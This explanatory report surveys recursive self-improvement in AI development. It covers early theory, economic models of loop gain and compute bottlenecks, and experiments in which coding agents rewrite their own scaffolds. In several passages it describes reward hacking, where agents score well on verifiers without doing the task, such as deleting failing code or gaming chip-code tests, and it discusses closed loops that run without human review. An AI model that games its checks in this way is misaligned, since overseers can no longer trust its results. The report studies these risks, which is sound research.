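# Recursive improvement across the AI development cycle: coding agents, tests, training data and the next model

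## The AI development cycle and how a gain can travel round it

The AI development cycle is the sequence of work a company follows to turn one AI model into the next. A model is a trained network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it behaves without added tools. To build a new model, engineers write software, assemble data, run experiments, run a very large computation to set the weights, and test the result. Companies now give much of this work to coding agents, which are models that read, write and run code over many steps using tools. A coding agent therefore helps build the model that the next coding agent will run on.

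The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, calls this growing delegation of research work AI R&D automation. Such automation could lead to a feedback loop in which better systems do more of the research and the research yields better systems. Writers usually call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), and they use the term in both a strict and a loose sense.

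In the strict sense, the term means full automation. The AI Security Institute uses it for a process that needs no human intervention. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable.

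In the loose sense, recursive self-improvement can involve people. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that creates a better one, which creates a better one in turn, but does not specify who else helps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly allows the loop to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A company whose agents write most of its code therefore has a recursive process only if the code leads to agents that are better at producing the next improvement. The loop gain is the fraction of an improvement in one generation's agent that returns as further improvement in the next.

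### Origins of the idea

Irving John Good, a British statistician, wrote in 1959 that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the full phrase "intelligence explosion" to Good's 1965 article. The core passage, reproduced in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. In the passage, Good infers the explosion directly from this, without discussing the data, tests, computing time or decisions involved in getting from one machine to its successor.

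*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with a later, stricter definition, under which self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its score on tasks.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the idea a mathematical form. His machine starts with a program in two parts, one that solves problems and one that searches for proofs. The program also holds axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores expected future success. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now brings more utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches, and the new code may replace even the proof searcher. Keeping the current code includes the option of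 switching to a better rewrite later, so a proved switch is the best one available given the machine's axioms and resources, and the machine cannot get stuck on a small local improvement. However, it must pass over any real improvement that it cannot prove. A company's coding agent can try almost anything, but the company then relies on tests, which sample how a program behaves and prove very little.

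In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described recursive improvement as a process in AI technology as a whole rather than within a single system. If advances in AI let developers gradually automate and speed up every human task, they will also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. No system needs to rewrite itself, because stable systems build other stable systems. The improvement comes from many separate services, some of which do development work. The conclusion depends on the premise that AI can speed up every human task, and it doesn't specify how fast the improvement would be. Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, both for fundamental innovations and for choosing where an automated search should look. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he wrote that relaxing a single bottleneck yields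 only incremental change, while breaking all of them would mean a revolution.

Drexler's picture is closer than the other to what AI companies do now. It also makes loop gain harder to work out, because a gain in one service has to pass through several others before it reaches the next agent.

### The stages

There is no widely accepted picture of the activities that make up AI research and development, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The order below is a simplification, because in practice the stages overlap and teams work on several at once.

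The cycle can start with the agent, which is a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The same model can make a strong or weak agent, depending on the scaffold.

The agent works on the research code and infrastructure that prepare data, launch experiments, spread a computation over many chips and restart it when a machine fails. Much of this is ordinary software engineering, except that an error may show up only weeks later, as a slightly worse model.

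The next stage is testing and evaluation. A verifier is anything that marks an output right or wrong, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a judge model or a person. An evaluation measures what a model or agent can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many developers share. In the following stage, verifiers also supply the signal a model learns from.

Training data feeds both pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the first long run on large amounts of data, mostly text and code. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's skills and behaviour, in large part through training environments. An environment is a task with a workspace and a verifier. The model attempts the task, the verifier scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model in response. The training run uses data, environments and computing time to produce new weights.

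After the training run, someone has to decide on the model's release. The date that matters for the cycle is when a company's own researchers get the model, which Toner and colleagues report is often before the public launch. Engineers combine the new weights with an existing or rewritten scaffold to make the next agent.

### One gain, followed round the cycle

Suppose a company's agent becomes better at making old code repositories run. A repository is a project's source code together with its history, and old ones tend to fail on modern computers because they depend on libraries that have since changed or disappeared. Getting one to work takes a programmer hours of tedious troubleshooting. Once the repository and its tests run, an engineer can turn it into practice tasks by undoing a past bug fix, asking a model to repair the fault, and using the project's own tests to check the repair.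 More working repositories therefore mean more practice tasks. The next model trains on them and makes a better agent, which gets still more repositories running.

The example is invented, but its middle part has a real counterpart. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop at which an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. The anecdote covers only the creation of the environments, and much more has to go right for the gain to travel all the way round the cycle.

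The skill must first work on the repositories the company has. An agent may improve on a benchmark of popular, tidy projects and still fail on the neglected ones the company has yet to use. The company must also have enough computing time to attempt thousands of repairs, and a pipeline that accepts what the agent produces.

A running repository is useful only if its tests separate good answers from bad. Some test suites check so little that a wrong repair passes, and others reject correct repairs because they require one particular wording or file layout. The agent could also have made the project "run" by deleting whatever failed. That would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a verifier without doing the intended task, and a model trained on the repository would then learn from faulty scores.

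A sound task can still add little to training. In training by trial and error, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so a task that it always or never solves provides almost no signal. Another small web application also adds little when the training set already has thousands like it. Training needs new kinds of tasks that are near the limit of the model's ability, and an agent that is good at getting old code running again may or may not supply them.

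If the company holds computing time for the training run fixed, the new tasks displace older ones, and the benefit is how much more the model learns from the new tasks than it would have from the old. More training on repairs can also make the model worse at other tasks. People choose among candidate models partly by their evaluation scores, so if the evaluations are not sensitive enough to detect a real improvement, the company may choose a different candidate and lose the gain.

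The loop may still fail at the last step, even if the gain is large. For example, the new model may be much better at fixing bugs but no better at reviving old repositories. Users then have a better product, but the skill that started the cycle has not improved, so the next round starts from the same place as the previous one. This is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's distinction between performance and the capacity to improve. Even if the model has become better at reviving repositories, the easy ones are gone by then and the remaining ones are harder.

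*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research operation mathematically, with separate terms for the part of a potential gain that survives the pipeline, the rising difficulty of further progress, and the delay before a gain returns as greater research productivity. An agent can repair a repository in minutes or hours, but the repair affects the next agent only after a training run, an evaluation and a decision.

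### Who does the work, who checks it, who decides

Accounts of automation often report how much of the work AI does. That figure leaves out who checks the work and who decides what happens next, which also determine whether a gain reaches the next stage. Within a single stage, the work, the check and the decision can each fall to a different person or system. In the example, the agent repairs the repository, a test suite checks the repair, and a researcher decides whether to include the batch in the training run.

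If a person has to inspect every repository, the stage's output depends on the number of inspectors, and doubling the agent's speed only lengthens the queue. Using a judge model instead removes the queue, but the model's mistakes may become part of the training material. Companies have already accepted that risk in many places. Toner and colleagues describe models that judge other models' outputs at massive scale to filter training data, support safety training and grade solutions.

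Deciding what research to do is another kind of labour. The workshop report distinguishes the tasks of research engineers, such as implementing experiments, fixing bugs, building simulation environments and collecting datasets, from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses, rank ideas, allocate computing time and design evaluations. Under this division, repairing old repositories is a task for engineers, but scientists judge whether they are worth repairing.

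People can remain in all of these roles without stopping the cycle. Under the definition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a loop can be highly closed even with many people working in it, as long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. From here on, this report uses "loop closure" in its more common sense, which is how much of an improvement cycle runs without a person doing, checking or deciding something. By that measure the same loop would be less closed, though gains might carry through it just as well.

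### What changes in the loop

Loops also differ in what they change, which affects how long an improvement lasts. An agent that solves a difficult dependency problem and saves a note or a small tool for next time has improved its scaffold but not the model's weights. This kind of loop can finish a cycle in hours, but it can only get more out of a model whose abilities are fixed. When the revived repositories are used in a training run, the weights change, and the improvement carries over to every later use of the model. The widest loop changes the research process itself. For example, an agent might work out which kinds of practice task produce the largest gains, run experiments to confirm it and redesign the training plan. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes a related distinction between optimising a single task, improving a system persistently, and improving the means of improvement,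 and reserves the term RSI for the last.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) is the broadest survey of research on such loops, covering 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It sorts the papers along two axes. The first is what the system improves, with the verifier as a separate category.

| What the system improves | Loop to which it mainly belongs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
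| Its behaviour in use: outputs, memory, skills, scaffold | Scaffold | 393 |
| Its policy, through training on data or rewards that it generates | Weights | 340 |
| The verifier that defines "better" | Any of the loops | 318 |
| The research process | Whole research process | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is the degree of loop closure, which Chen and colleagues judge by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a test suite or judge model provides the validation signal automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second category.

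Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external verifier, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria of improvement. This distinction is independent of the one between the strict and loose senses of RSI. For example, a company could remove every person from the repository cycle and keep marking the results with the same fixed tests. That would be RSI in the AI Security Institute's sense but bounded self-refinement in the survey's. Chen and colleagues base their distinction on the verifier because they find that self-improvement has gone furthest where the verifier is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest verifiers and a model's own opinion of its work as the weakest.

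The survey has limits as a guide to practice. A single annotator checked the classification, about one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were off topic, and work inside the leading companies is included only where those companies publish it. The survey's grid also sorts each advance by what it improves, so a system that improves its outputs, then its verifier, then its research method appears in three separate cells, with no record that one development led to the next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They considered adding a third axis to record these links but left it out because they knew of no measurement in the 1,250 papers that they could use for it.

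## Models of when the cycle speeds up and when it stalls

Models of the cycle can show how strong the links between its stages must be for it to keep speeding up, but they can't provide the measurement that Chen and colleagues found missing.

### Speeding up one stage

The simplest model is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about jobs with several parts. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

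S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a company takes 100 days to produce each model generation: 40 days of coding, 15 of testing, 15 of data work and 30 of waiting on training compute. Agents that code eight times faster cut the 40 days to 5, so a generation takes 65 days and the company works 1.54 times as fast. If agents also make testing and data work three times faster, the total falls to 45 days, or 2.22 times the original speed. Even if all three stages took no time, the 30 days of waiting would limit the company to 3.33 times its original speed. Returns shrink well before that limit. Once coding takes only 5 of the 65 days, doubling its speed again saves just 2.5 days.

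Toner and colleagues drew several pictures of AI R&D automation from their workshop. In the one based on Amdahl's law, agents write code and run experiments, people still devise research programmes and operate data centres, and progress stays at a manageable pace. The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but tasks can be added or shortened. Researchers may find that each advance requires some new human contribution, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie. Agents may also find a way to train an equally good model with less computing, which would shorten the 30-day wait. A company can't tell from faster coding alone whether the other stages will speed up too. Toner and colleagues point out that a bottleneck nobody has observed may not exist, or may not yet have begun to limit progress.

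### Loop gain and the length of a generation

Amdahl's law describes a one-time change in speed. If the agent then stays the same, the hypothetical company keeps producing a generation every 65 days. For the pace to keep rising, each new model has to make the agent better, and how much better depends on the loop gain, g.

Each generation's gain is g times the previous one. If the agent improves by 10% and g is 0.5, the next generation gains a further 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and the total approaches about 20%. When g is below 1, the total approaches the original gain divided by 1 − g. If g is 1, every generation brings another 10%. If g is 1.2, the gains grow with each generation, from 10% to 12% to 14.4% and so on.

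Progress can continue when the loop gain, g, is below 1, because companies keep adding researchers and chips. The loop multiplies the effect of those additions, doubling it when g is 0.5. But with a gain below 1, progress depends on these additions and fades if they end.

Loop gain is defined per generation, so progress per year also depends on how long a generation takes. With g at 1 and a 10% gain each generation, the invented company's agent improves by about 42% a year if a generation takes 100 days. If a generation takes 45 days, the agent more than doubles in a year.

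The length of a generation also limits how explosive growth can become. Many models of AI progress use continuous equations, in which an improvement feeds back at once, and in some of them capability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead models progress as discrete steps that each take time. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each one adds. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the steps shorten fast enough for their durations to add up to a finite total. For example, if the first step takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many steps fit into four years.

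A minimum generation length also changes the course of growth short of infinity, which few people expect growth to reach. If each generation adds the same percentage to capability, progress speeds up while agents are shortening the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes steadily exponential, at a faster rate than at the start, and it eventually levels off as capability nears some ceiling. In the invented company, the 30-day training wait sets the minimum. Other loops take from seconds, for a change to the scaffold, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

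### The race between labour and harder ideas

In these examples g is simply a chosen number. A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives a way to derive it. Applied to AI, the model says that

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is research efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, so growth slows if the research staff stays fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

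AI changes the outcome because research labour can grow along with A. If AI systems do the research and become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β, meaning the extra labour more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.7, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% when β is 0.5 and lowers it by about 13% when β is 0.9.

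The ratio λ/β is the loop gain in this model. A permanent 10% increase in labour eventually raises A by about 10% times λ/β, and that increase in A produces the next increase in labour.

The derivation assumes that AI can do everything a human researcher does, which overstates what present systems can do. It also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but never more capable, which is too restrictive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes the result as a labour explosion and something of a lower bound on what such systems could do.

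Existing estimates don't settle whether λ or β is larger. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a 2024 survey of research productivity in several fields, which found that λ may exceed β, though the evidence was imperfect and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio from growth rates. If A grows at a steady rate, the effect of rising labour must exactly offset the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They measure A by the computing needed to train a model to a given level, and estimate that both A and research effort have roughly tripled each year. That gives a ratio of about 1. They also list other estimates of A's growth, from 1.5 times a year for pre-training small models to ten times for the whole development process. With the same growth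 in effort, these give ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1.

### When labour cannot replace compute

Researchers also need computing time to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve little. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace L in the growth model with a mixture of labour and research compute. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other.

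If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, perhaps because choosing experiments more carefully makes most of them unnecessary. Growth then accelerates if λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research, so with a weight of one half, growth accelerates only if λ is more than twice β.

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double it. Runaway growth would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as A rose. But then a fixed human staff could have caused runaway growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

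One study tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies shifted strongly towards it. A simple reading of the data gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

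However, an experiment may be informative only if it is close in size to the largest current models. Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model therefore counts experiments of that size instead of raw computing. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending fell. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot replace experiments at all.

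The available data don't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not one third, the estimates would be unaffected, but if it changed over time, both would be distorted. The near-zero estimate is especially sensitive to this problem, because the assumption amounts to fixing the number of large experiments that every company could run. The one-third figure is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

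A company can also relieve a compute bottleneck by buying more chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing that helps to produce still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the effects of research in one sector on research in others. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity, or infinite growth at a finite date, within six years. If each generation took some minimum time, growth would be very fast but finite.

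Forethought, a research organisation, has published rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds do not measure how fast each loop would run. Chip production has the highest odds but is slow because it depends on building factories.

### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine and quantify these pieces. They avoid the term RSI and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI improves. A machine that can design better machines may therefore not cause an intelligence explosion, contrary to Good's argument.

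Their calibration divides the loop into three links and multiplies their strengths. The loop sustains acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

The first link is the effect of research effort on algorithmic efficiency, and its strength is the ratio of about 1 described above. This link assumes that human work, AI work and experiments all add to a single quantity of research effort, so AIs doing research face the same rising difficulty that human researchers have faced.

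Greater efficiency then has to produce a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to place models on a common scale across many benchmarks. They assume that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. On that assumption, past models imply that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the index.

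They have almost no evidence for the remaining link, from a more capable model back to research effort, so they calculate how strong it would need to be. Efficiency has tripled each year while research effort also tripled, mostly through more staff and chips. For AI to sustain this pace without those additions, the seven points gained in a year would have to triple research effort on their own. That requires about 15% more effort for each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

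For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when the evidence for any productivity gain was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Multiplying the three links gives a loop gain of about 0.56.

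Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate their own gains and labour is only part of research effort. It is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising as models become more useful to researchers. The latest models could therefore have a much higher return, even if the average since early 2025 is below the threshold.

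The result is also sensitive to the other links. The top row of the table below uses the paper's inputs, and each other row changes one input.

| Inputs | Extra research effort needed per point | Loop gain if AI supplies 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's inputs: efficiency triples each year | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows ten times a year | 7% | 1.2 |
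| Efficiency improves models half as much as assumed | 31% | 0.28 |

The tenfold figure is a published estimate, and it alone would reverse the conclusion. The bottom row is hypothetical, but it is worth considering because Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that many past algorithmic advances gave their full benefit only in larger training runs. If so, better algorithms would improve models less when compute stopped growing. They suggest that researchers short of compute would look for algorithms that suit small runs, which might avoid this problem.

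Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a July note with the same title as the paper, published through METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They identify the link from capability to algorithmic progress as the most uncertain, and conclude that nobody can rule out a substantial acceleration. Better measurement would help, but according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels no model has reached.

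An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up until the other accounts for nearly all the computation, which is another case of Amdahl's law. Some parts also have a limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity can at most double in speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples, so early success is little evidence of whether they can reach the higher ones. The loop might also improve only the narrow skills that AI research needs. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

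### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, examines the uncertain link without relying on what staff say about their own productivity. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He then asks how much faster every researcher would have to work, at every task, to match the benefit of the coding agents.

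In his simplest model, coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps only with coding. Research output is the product of code and non-code work, each raised to the power of its share of time. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Amdahl's law appears to rule this out. If half the job is thinking, reading results and deciding what to try, and AI speeds up none of it, then even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. The two calculations differ because code and thinking stay in fixed proportions under Amdahl's law, whereas in Kwa's formula extra code can replace some of the thinking. A researcher might try ten versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best. The objection to Kwa's formula is that research may not allow this substitution, in which case non-coding work is a strict bottleneck.

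He replies that if non-coding work were a strict bottleneck, a researcher with instant coding would spend all the freed time on it and do twice as much. That would need only twice as much code, so code output could at most double. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase, which a strict bottleneck can't explain if researchers write only the code they need.

For less extreme cases, Kwa varies the elasticity of substitution, this time between code and non-code work, and calculates what else must be true for code output to rise eightfold.

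| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

He rejects values below 0.5 because they imply an implausible speed-up and very little time spent on code. The uplift barely changes across the table because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for thinking, only a very large speed-up can explain the extra code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, a modest speed-up is enough, because researchers move most of their time into coding. The effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which gives the note its title.

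The argument holds only if researchers use their time well and a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If people write code because it has become easy or enjoyable, the eightfold increase is compatible with a strict bottleneck after all. Kwa considers it a real possibility that this is happening, and that some of the code is longer than necessary or barely useful. When he assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

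Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it should be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. Counting lines can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure what the extra code is worth.

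Kwa's figure also covers labour alone. He cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.8 would then make research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Under this model, researchers can be more than twice as productive while the company's overall progress is less than twice as fast, which is consistent with what Anthropic said in April 2026.

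The loop gain can also be modest when the uplift is large. Replacing the survey's fourfold figure with Kwa's 2.5 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues lowers the return from 9% to about 6% per point and the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.37. Giving labour Greenblatt's weight lowers the loop gain further, to about 0.2. These figures exclude any AI help with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

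## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own scaffolding

In the shortest improvement loop, a coding agent edits the scaffold of a coding agent, often its own. Researchers can run dozens of cycles and measure the results. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof that a change to its own code would be beneficial, but most of these experiments test changes on benchmark tasks instead.

### An archive of edited agents

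*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent, made up of a fixed model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and the machine then repeats five steps.

1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
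2. Propose an edit. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and describes one feature to add.
3. Make the edit. The parent writes the feature into its own codebase, which produces a child agent.
4. Test the child. It first tries ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it tries 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a larger set.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

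On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, 80 rounds of edits raised the share of tasks solved from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were the kind a human programmer might make. They let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single string, and attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

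The archive helps because a promising line of agents can continue after a bad edit. Scores dropped twice in the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest version, a poor change made later ones harder. Agents could not edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

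The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that better coders are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing, across finished search trees, the score used to choose each parent with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

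Their machine therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

estimated promise of an agent = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants / tests taken by the agent and all its descendants

Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests and its three children pass two of ten each. Together the family passes 12 of 40, or 30%. Agent B passes only four of ten, but its three children pass six of ten each, so its family passes 22 of 40, or 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, even though A's own score is higher. The choice is partly random, so that families that have been tested little still get a chance, and it becomes less random as the budget runs out.

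This estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after Wang and colleagues removed the test results most directly tied to the answer. But the best descendant's score is an imperfect measure of an agent's promise, because an agent with many descendants has more chances of a very good one. The score therefore partly reflects how much search effort went into that family.

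The machine also separates creating agents from testing them. It tests agents on one task at a time and can stop testing a child that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

With the same starting agent and 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing, using 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231.

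### Keeping the deciding score private

A loop that selects agents by their scores may produce agents that are good only at raising those scores. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, reduce this risk by hiding the score used to select agents. Their system, Weco AI's AIDE², found seven successive improvements to a research agent in eight days.

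In the inner loop, the research agent receives a program and a public score to improve. It edits the program until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one version, which the system grades on private data. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving programming puzzles that have no perfect answer, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The research agent's grade is its average private score.

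In the outer loop, another agent looks at earlier versions of the research agent and their grades and rewrites the best one. The new version replaces it only if its grade is higher. All versions have the same budget, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites. The seven it accepted raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent divides its effort among five search strategies, whereas the original always worked on its best solution so far. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which shortened a typical prompt by a factor of 7 to 50, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts.

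Some of the accepted code may do nothing useful. The final agent has a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later benchmarks, it never changed the agent's choice. Grades are noisy, and the team acknowledges that a single false acceptance can misdirect the rest of the search.

The hidden score may also have discouraged reward hacking. On 38 test cases involving low-level chip code, the rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the loop never selected for a lower rate. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

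### Selecting changes without task scores

Running every candidate on benchmark tasks takes up much of the time in these loops. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes that step from the search. Its method, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), examines an agent's code and lists seven weaknesses, each with a proposed fix. It applies each fix to a separate copy of this parent agent. Automatic checks discard copies that don't run or lack a required interface. A model then reads the surviving code, decides which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and combines a compatible set in one new agent. If the new agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the parent.

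Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten generations with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its success rate on a fixed set of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. From the same starting agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%. Each method's lead over ELITE amounts to fewer than two tasks, and the other two methods had used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches. ELITE took 4.9 hours, compared with 43.2 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 15.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

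Without the automatic checks, the final agent solved 59.4% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the agent it started from. Task scores were also still useful where it was practical to collect them. In a single run, a variant that tested all seven copies on 30 of the tasks and kept the best one reached 91.7%.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes another method, SelfSearch, in which agents modify themselves using records of earlier modifications. SelfSearch also uses no task scores during the search. Average success rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

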